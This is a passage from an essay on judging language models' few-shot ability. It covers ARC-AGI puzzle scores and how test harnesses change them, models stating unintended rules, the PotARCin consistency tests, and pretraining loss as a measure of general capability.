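Gendron and colleagues were therefore too quick to infer from low scores that these models lack the basic components of abstract reasoning. But a model that needs thousands of training examples to adjust its input has not learned the task from a few demonstrations. LLaMA 2 may have had most of what it needed to solve the puzzles but little few-shot ability on them.

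## ARC-AGI puzzles: scores, stated rules and comparisons with people

After its embedding layer was trained, LLaMA 2 could solve most of Gendron and colleagues' tasks, but not the ARC-AGI puzzles. François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and they have become the best-known test of whether a machine can work out a rule from a few examples. The leading models now solve nearly all of them. How much their scores show about few-shot ability is still disputed, partly because a correct answer doesn't show which rule the model used.

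### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and then a grid that the solver has to change in the same way. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. A language model usually reads them as text, with one digit for each colour. This is a very small puzzle in the same style:

```
Demonstration 1
3 3 0 0        0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0   ->   0 0 0 0
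7 7 7 0        7 7 7 0

Demonstration 2
0 8 8 8        0 8 8 8
0 0 0 0   ->   0 0 0 0
0 0 4 0        0 0 0 0

Test
6 0 0 0
0 0 0 0   ->   ?
0 2 2 2
```

Most people would say the rule is to keep the longer line and erase the shorter one, which leaves only the three 2s. But the demonstrations also fit a rule of keeping the colour with the higher number, which would leave only the 6. A person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to use the second rule, since orange (7) isn't obviously higher than green (3), but a model that reads digits might. If the test grid had a line of 9s instead of 2s, both rules would give the same answer, and a correct grid wouldn't show which one the solver had used.

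These puzzles are few-shot by construction, because the prompt conveys the rule only through demonstrations. Nostalgebraist's objection to the arithmetic tests, that GPT-3 had little to learn from 50 examples of an operation it already knew, therefore doesn't apply in the same way. Blind guessing is also nearly useless, because even this 12-cell grid allows a trillion different answers.

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills from limited experience. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applies this definition to a single puzzle, where the demonstrations are the experience and the rule is the skill. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only the basic knowledge that people have from early on, such as what an object is, how to count and how simple shapes relate, together with a preference for simple rules. A solver that has practised on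 thousands of similar puzzles starts with much more than that. If two systems both score 80%, one after 400 practice puzzles and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

### The rise in scores

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, offered $600,000 in 2024 for an open program that solved more than 85% of 100 hidden puzzles. The best entry solved about 54%. Soon after, a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on a different hidden set (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough.

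The foundation replied with harder puzzles of the same kind, ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored only 3%, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
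| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguishes between the best models. Ten models on the list scored 98.5%, which may mean that the last puzzle or two have disputable answers. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved four fifths of ARC-AGI-2 but almost none of ARC-AGI-3, so a model that can infer rules from finished examples can't necessarily find them by trial and error.

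Whether these scores are above or below human level depends on which people they are compared with. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to the organisers' report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). People in a larger study averaged 64% on the somewhat easier public set. The pre-release o3 therefore scored higher than the average participant in that study but lower than the two people who tried the hidden puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. Untrained people can therefore solve every puzzle, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%, because a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would still have qualified.

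### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In ARC-AGI-3, the model gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a set of permitted actions. It is not told the rules or the goal and gets no demonstrations, so it has to produce its own examples by acting and watching what changes. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with a human baseline, which is the median for people who completed that level. A score of 100% means the model finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

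This standard is higher than it appears because the baseline excludes everyone who failed the level. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test appeared in March. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official test setup, which deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to reinterpret the game each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

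OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long, instead of losing the beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

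ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups when the model came out in September, according to its account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
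| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference on the standard setup but hardly any with the adapter. On the standard setup, the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none. Perhaps a model without hidden reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the standard setup keeps, but ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

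Comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% with GPT-6's 99.9% thus mixes a change of model with a change of setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made this criticism when OpenAI used the 99.9% score to announce that artificial general intelligence had arrived. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, which is still a huge gain for that period.

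GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% in November also depended on the adapted setup. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure for it on the standard setup as 70.3%. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. ARC Prize lists 97.72% for Fable, presumably also with an adapter. If so, Fable leads on the standard setup and Astra on the adapted one.

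According to ARC Prize, the standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its makers designed for it. Both now appear on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The adapter seems the better guide to few-shot ability. The human testers could remember their earlier thoughts, and erasing a person's thoughts after every move would be a poor way to test their ability to learn a game. The adapter also gives the model no information about the games, so anything Astra learned about their rules during play came from playing them.

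The foundation's action counts support this reading. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Action counts are closer to Chollet's definition than the percentage of puzzles solved because they measure how much experience of the game the model needed, although they don't include its experience from training.

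Other setups give the model much more help. Zeng and colleagues' software, Schema, makes a model write each game's mechanism as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. It reached about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing the models' weights. These scores are inflated because Schema replayed every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. But the replays probably don't explain the whole gap between 95% and Sol's official score of 13.3%. Sol evidently had far more ability than its official score showed, but needed a method designed by other people to use it.

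### Correct grids and unintended rules

A correct grid in the small puzzle above might come from comparing lengths or from comparing digits. Beger and colleagues investigated how often models reach correct answers through such different rules by asking them to state their rule along with the answer. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or top and bottom. Each model had one attempt per puzzle.

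On text grids, o3 scored 77.1% at medium effort without tools and 75.6% when it could run Python code. People had scored 73% in an earlier study, so o3 had reached human level if judged by accuracy alone.

The team then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was "intended" if it used the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, "unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This fitted the demonstrations but produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule took the values that occurred least often and returned the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

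These are the rules behind the correct grids, for models with tools:

| | Intended (%) | Unintended (%) | Incorrect (%) | Impossible to classify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of the grids it got right, compared with about 7% for people. In o3's run without tools, which scored 77.1%, the figure was nearly 32%. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can substantially overestimate how well a model grasps the abstractions the puzzles were meant to test.

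The comparison with people is less certain than those two figures suggest, because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too vague to judge. If the rules behind all of these answers were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many participants probably wrote carelessly, and leaving the unclear rules out gives 9%. o3 gave both a correct grid and an intended rule on 55% of all puzzles, compared with at least 54% for people, or about 67% if their unclear rules resembled the others. The difference is very likely real, but it could be modest.

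The people also saw coloured pictures, while the models read digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might also use numerical shortcuts if they had to work from digits, and nobody has tested this. They reply that claims about humanlike reasoning in models rest on scores from these digit grids. This answers anyone who has made such a claim, but an unintended rule isn't necessarily a failure of few-shot ability. A model that finds a strange regularity in three examples has still learned it from them. If the regularity was an accident of those examples, though, the rule will fail on new ones.

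A model's stated rule is reasonable evidence of how it solved the puzzle, since the rule matched the grid the model produced in more than 90% of the cases the team checked, including those where the grid was wrong. A model could still find its answer in one way and describe it in another. The type of rule also varied between runs. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times, it stayed the same in all three runs for only about 55% of them, so a single strange rule is weak evidence of how a model generally handles that puzzle.

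Strict marking also lowered Claude's score. Without tools, it rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if one accepts correct grids with extra brackets or commas, while o3's doesn't change. This shrinks the apparent gap between the two models from 17 points to less than 5.

### Pictures and changed codes

When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures instead of digits, accuracy collapsed. Without tools, o3 fell from 77.1% to 5.6%. The rules fared better, as these results with tools show. (The figures for intended rules include puzzles where the grid was wrong. Those for text follow from the shares that Beger and colleagues publish.)

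| | Text: correct grid (%) | Text: intended rule (%) | Pictures: correct grid (%) | Pictures: intended rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

When puzzles were shown as pictures instead of text, o3's accuracy fell by 46 points, but the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule fell by only 17 points. It often stated the right rule but failed to produce the correct grid. Claude's two measures fell by about the same amount, so accuracy fell more than rule-stating for two of the three models. With text, Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3 did, although its grid accuracy was 20 points lower.

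Much of the difficulty with pictures was perceptual. The models misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused the colours. These mistakes affected 49% of o3's attempts with tools and 77% of Gemini's. At medium effort, o3's accuracy on pictures rose from 5.6% to 29.2% when it could run Python, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grid. Beger and colleagues cite studies of Bongard problems, visual puzzles in which the solver has to say what separates two groups of pictures. Models seemed to struggle more with seeing than with reasoning there too. A low score on pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model can't infer rules.

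Producing a large grid can also be difficult in itself. In puzzles about cleaning up a pattern, the solver has to remove stray cells and copy everything else exactly. People solved 89% of these, and o3, with text and tools, solved 47%. In the counting puzzles, where the answer is often just a row or column of a few cells, o3 solved 80% and people solved 61%.

To find out whether models had become dependent on the digits, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. The code is arbitrary, so a solver that reasons about shapes should do equally well with either version. They tested GPT-5.2 twice on the public puzzles:

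| | Digits (%) | Symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2 and 80.8 | 63.2 and 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5 and 23.5 | 16.8 and 13.5 |

The average loss was 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2, where it was a third of the score. Beger and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 had trained on ARC puzzles and become too used to their digits. Alternatively, punctuation may be harder to read as a grid, because a tokeniser may join neighbouring marks or the model may mistake them for programming code. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would separate these explanations, because it would change the encoding without introducing unfamiliar characters. GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in an encoding it had probably never seen used for them, so the result doesn't support the view that familiarity explains all of its success.

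### Five uses of one rule

Somebody who has understood a rule can do more with it than complete one grid. *PotARCin*, published in September 2026, tests five further uses. After seeing the demonstrations, the model has to

- write a Python program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new pair that does;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

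The model gets each request separately, so it can't see its earlier answers. A program that implements the rule checks the results. The idea comes from research on "Potemkin understanding", in which a model can define a concept correctly but then misuse it in ways that no person who gave that definition would.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and on 50 new puzzles they made by hand. To pass a puzzle in full, a model had to succeed at all five uses.

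| Model | Old puzzles: ordinary answer (%) | Old: all five uses (%) | Expected if the five were independent (%) | New puzzles: ordinary answer (%) | New: all five uses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17 | 2 |

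Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on ordinary answers but passed all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5, and about as often as Claude. Ordinary scores therefore don't show differences in how well models can use the rules they find.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because passing all of five tests is less likely than passing one. If the chance of passing each test is 85% and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all five is 0.85⁵, or 44%. The middle column shows the same calculation using each model's own results. Every model did better than its figure in that column, as expected when some puzzles are easy in every respect and others are hard.

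Beger and colleagues therefore compared five different uses with five attempts at the same use, on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed in full. Testing each of the five uses once produced at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for testing a single use five times. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it nearly disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) when the request to invent a new pair is left out. Much of what the five tests revealed on these puzzles was that GPT-5.4 is unreliable, which repeating one test would also have shown. Unreliability is a weakness, but it doesn't mean the model lacks the rule.

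A further analysis considers only puzzles for which the model wrote a correct program. When the model gave a wrong answer to another request, its program agreed with that answer only about a fifth of the time. Beger and colleagues treat this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so the figure was almost bound to be low. The error rates are more informative. After writing a correct program, GPT-5.4 misjudged about 3% of the pairs it had to classify, invented an invalid pair 18% of the time and failed to work backwards 13% of the time. It usually applied the rule properly, but its lapses would be surprising in a person who could write the program.

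Several rules may also fit the same demonstrations. In one puzzle, each row of a 3 by 3 grid takes a colour that depends on where its grey cell is. One published program extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions, which fits the demonstrations but which a solver couldn't be expected to guess. The benchmark avoids such extensions where possible. Even so, a model that rejects a "valid" pair, or accepts an "invalid" one, may be following a different rule that fits the demonstrations equally well. The invalid pairs that models wrongly accepted most often came from people's mistakes, some of which may have been sensible readings of an ambiguous puzzle.

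There is no formal human baseline for the five uses. People averaged 64% on ordinary answers to the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, so we shouldn't assume they would pass all five uses more than 58% of the time. Many couldn't write the program. For the new puzzles, Beger and colleagues checked only that at least one colleague other than the puzzle's author could find the answer, given several attempts.

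This matters for the most dramatic result, the scores of 1% to 8% on new puzzles. Scores for ordinary answers also fell steeply on those puzzles, to between 17% and 64%. The new puzzles may be harder, as Beger and colleagues believe, or the models may have been too familiar with the old ones. Without human scores on both sets, nobody can say how much each contributed. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and none was as recent as GPT-6. The result is a good reason to repeat the test with current models, but it doesn't establish a limit on what they can learn.

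### Practice before and during the test

The old puzzles in *PotARCin* were an easy case for the models because developers have trained on them. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were both reportedly trained on them, and Beger and colleagues think other leading models probably were too. Chollet published those puzzles for practice, so training on them isn't cheating. But a model trained on hundreds of rules involving gravity, symmetry and enclosed shapes may need the demonstrations only to recognise a familiar rule. ARC Prize reports its main scores on hidden puzzles for this reason, though models can still learn the style and concepts from the public ones.

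Some systems use test-time training, in which a program adjusts a model's weights on the demonstrations before the model answers, so the demonstrations serve as training data as well as a prompt. The winning entry of 2024 did this with a fine-tuned language model and added many altered copies of the puzzles as extra training data. Such a system may well have few-shot ability, because it acquires a rule from a handful of examples. But its score depends on both the model and the training procedure, so it can't show what the model would have learned from the prompt alone.

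Solving ARC puzzles doesn't require a language model. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that started with random weights and trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card. Its only training data were the public training puzzles and the demonstrations of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The model solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. All of its training data is known, which isn't true of any commercial model. By Chollet's definition, its 44% may therefore be a better sign of efficient learning than a much higher score from a model with an unknown amount of training. It did have an advantage over a person, because it could train on the demonstrations of all the test puzzles together.

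Four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 competition, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so these gains can't have come from calling the largest commercial models.

Frieder (2026) built one of the systems, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, from many parts around an open model from the Qwen family. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately write and test candidate programs for the rule, and another agent inspects and revises the results. Unlike ordinary few-shot prompting, this uses the demonstrations as tests, since a program that fails on one of them must be wrong. For ARC-AGI-3, the agents keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, and no weights change on the test games. The best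 submissions scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards. Frieder attributes the results to many design and training choices together, so they shouldn't be credited to the Qwen model's few-shot ability alone.

### Reading a high or a low score

High scores on hidden puzzles are hard to explain by guessing or memorisation, because nobody can guess a whole grid and the puzzles have never been published. To solve 95.8% of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 must be finding rules in the demonstrations that work on new grids. That is few-shot ability in a plain sense of the term, even if long practice with similar puzzles made it possible. The score is much weaker evidence that the model finds the same rules as a person or learns as efficiently.

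A low score can have causes other than a limited ability to learn. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared almost unable to learn a game when the test setup kept deleting its thoughts, and o3 had earlier failed puzzles shown as images even though it could often state their rules. Before concluding from a low score that a model's ability to learn is limited, testers should at least give it a format it can read, let it keep a record of its own work, and check whether it can describe the rule.

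Puzzle makers could also make correct answers more informative. In the puzzle at the start, a test grid with a line of 2s distinguishes the length rule from the digit rule, but one with a line of 9s does not. The programs behind *PotARCin* can generate many grids for the same rule, so a tester could choose grids where the likely shortcuts give wrong answers and count the puzzle as solved only if the model gets several right.

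## Measures of general language ability across many models

Most of the benchmarks described so far cover narrow kinds of work. A model that can find the rule behind a grid puzzle may still write poor summaries. In 2020, nostalgebraist cared little about GPT-3's individual scores, because GPT-2 had been impressive for doing so many things well that skill at "question answering" in particular seemed trivial. If general command of language is what matters, researchers should try to measure it directly, rather than through a list of tasks whose scores also depend on the prompt and the scoring rule.

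Researchers have tried to measure general language ability across models by testing how well each model predicts ordinary text, by training every model on a task before testing it, and by combining many benchmarks into one score. Any such measure needs construct validity, which means that the score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models, and many relied on vague or disputed definitions of what they measured. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to define the ability first, keep unrelated skills (such as following a required format) from affecting the score, and justify the link between the score and the ability. The first step is already difficult for general language understanding,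 which has no agreed definition.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a base model's average surprise at text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A program gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm. It does the same for every other token in the text and averages the results:

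loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, the surprise values are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and the loss is their average, 1.54. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 4.6, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over 4.6 tokens at each step. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

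Nobody has to rewrite a task or interpret an answer to get this number, because predicting the next token is what a base model does anyway. But the figure depends on how a model splits text into tokens. As in multiple-choice scoring, measuring per byte avoids this:

bits per byte = (loss ÷ ln 2) × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's loss followed the curve L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is the computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations each). The largest model used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the curve gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts this to 2.50 bits per token. If a token covers four bytes on average, a common rule of thumb for English, that is 0.62 bits per byte. A model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token and tokens averaging five bytes would have a higher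 loss per token but would predict text better, at 0.58 bits per byte.

In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of English text and estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, according to *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011). A character of plain English text is one byte, so GPT-3's figure is near the bottom of Shannon's range, though the comparison is rough because the texts were different. The 2011 paper also gives a figure of 1.75 bits for a very simple program that predicts each word from the two before it. By these estimates, people's knowledge of grammar and the world beyond such short patterns lowers the figure by only 0.45 to 1.15 bits per character, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in understanding.

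### From better prediction to general ability

nost sets out the argument that connects loss with general ability. To predict human writing perfectly, a model would have to be able to continue a textbook on advanced geometry, a debate among the world's leading economists and a translation between any two languages. Almost any ability that people use in writing would help to lower the loss, so loss covers far more than a list of benchmark tasks could. Nost accepted this, and also accepted that loss would keep falling as developers added computation and data.

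Nost disagreed with the enthusiasts about how quickly lower loss makes a model smarter. A model can lower its loss by learning names, spelling and stock phrases. The abilities that people care about most might depend on the last tiny fraction of a bit, so small that detecting it would take an enormous test text. In 2021, nost expected larger models to be very useful but "banal", and not smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. The ARC-AGI scores of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that forecast, although later stages of training contributed to them. Nost was right about the trend in loss and still got the forecast wrong, which illustrates how little loss alone indicates about what a model will be able to do.

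The modern case for loss also starts from compression. A program can store text in fewer bits by giving shorter codes to the tokens a model predicts are likely, so the best predictor is also the best compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most progress in AI comes from training better compressors, and that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence this produces. Pachocki proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards.

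### Smooth loss and uneven scores

On GPT-3's curve, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 10%, and this relationship held through the largest model. The few-shot scores were much less regular. In the comments on the 2020 post, nostalgebraist sorted the tests by how the scores changed with model size. On OpenBookQA, PIQA and most of the reading tests, scores had nearly levelled off well below those of fine-tuned models. On BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions) and two other tests, scores were too noisy to show whether a larger model would do better. On the ARC science questions and many of the translation tests, scores were still rising. Nostalgebraist took this variation as evidence against a general reasoner, since the loss had improved smoothly.

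The way multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into marks can explain some of the unevenness. Suppose three models of increasing size assign these probabilities to the correct answer and to the most tempting wrong one:

| Model | Correct answer | Most tempting wrong answer | Surprise at the correct answer (nats) | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2.30 | right |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.61 | wrong |
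| Large | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.92 | right |

As computation increases, a model gives steadily more probability to the correct answer, but its response goes from right to wrong and back. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied this effect across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They found that each of the several steps from the log-probability of the correct answer to accuracy weakened the relationship between performance and computation. To forecast accuracy, a researcher has to predict how much probability a model will give to the specific wrong answers offered as well as to the right one. Pretraining loss helps little with this, because it depends only on the probability of the tokens that appear in a text.

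Steady underlying improvement can therefore produce an uneven accuracy curve. This explanation doesn't cover tests where the model wrote its own answer, such as GPT-3's arithmetic tests, but there a single wrong digit could make the whole answer wrong. Performance is also easier to predict when averaged over many tasks. Among models trained on the same data, loss predicts the average error quite accurately, even when the error on a particular task is hard to predict.

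Du and colleagues (2024) found a closer connection between loss and ability. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed equally well on a variety of tasks if they shared the same training text, tokens and architecture. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even on measures that give partial credit. Strict scoring therefore can't explain every sudden gain. In Xie, Liang and colleagues' artificial experiment, however, larger models learned more from their prompts even when their loss was no lower. Equal loss may thus be a good sign of equal ability among carefully matched models without guaranteeing equal few-shot ability in general.

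### OpenAI's record of falling loss

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models back to GPT-3.5. The record covers 13 models, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months from February to November (0.12) than in the three years before (0.07).

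The factor of seven depends on where one draws the trend lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting them give factors between about four and ten. The cause of the change is also in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would make the old slope unusually flat and the new one unusually steep, so neither would be a good guide to the long run.

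The period when loss barely changed is better evidence of how well loss measures general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was much more capable, and the 2023 version of GPT-4 could hardly have matched its ARC-AGI results. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and the shift to models that reason before answering.

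*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar record for Anthropic's models. Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement-learning stage at all.

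Capability indices do not show a change of pace in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers proposed a hypothesis in December that could explain the difference. Models vary in how well they predict a single token and in how much they benefit from writing many tokens before they answer. Capability tests usually let a model write at length, so better long reasoning can raise its scores while its loss stays the same. If the hypothesis is right, loss measures only the first of these abilities in current models, and users may depend more on the second.

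### The text behind the number

A loss figure also depends on the text that the tester chooses. A model trained on encyclopaedias will have a lower loss on an encyclopaedia than a model trained on conversations, but this is weak evidence of which model has the better general command of language. OpenAI used code, so a developer could lower a new model's loss by training it on more code, without improving its grasp of, say, legal English. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern about OpenAI's graph. For the same reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, decided against using loss to compare models trained on different collections of text. They used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, and accepted that the results would be noisier.

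Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested how much the choice of text matters. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying base model on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, corrected for differences in tokenisation, and used only text newer than the models' training data so that none could have memorised it. Losses on the three collections were closely correlated across models, though losses on single datasets were less so, and the main results hardly depended on which collection Ivanov used. This is good evidence that a broad enough sample of text gives a fairly stable ranking, at least for these models.

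Ivanov then used a straight-line formula to predict each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which o3 scored 149, from its release date and its base model's loss. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight scores were rising overall. Lower loss is associated with higher capability, but base models with equal loss can lead to finished models of quite different ability. The sample was small, with nineteen models from overlapping families, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading commercial models.

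In unusual cases, loss can also fail completely as a measure of ability. In Ivanov's example, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, even if it is highly capable in every other way. No developer would build such a model by accident, but if loss became the basis for safety limits, as Pachocki proposes, a developer might have a reason to keep the measured loss high. Goodhart's law, which nostalgebraist applied to benchmark scores in 2020, would then apply to loss as well.

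By Bean and colleagues' standards, loss does better than most benchmarks because it has an exact definition and involves no answer format. It is weaker as a measure of understanding, because it averages over everything that helps with prediction, from punctuation to physics, and doesn't show which ability improved. To study few-shot ability, a researcher could compare a model's loss on an answer with and without demonstrations, using a rule the model can't have encountered before. The difference would show how much information the model got from the demonstrations. However, the researcher would have to choose a task and write a prompt, so the measure would no longer be free of task coercion.

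### Food at the end of the maze

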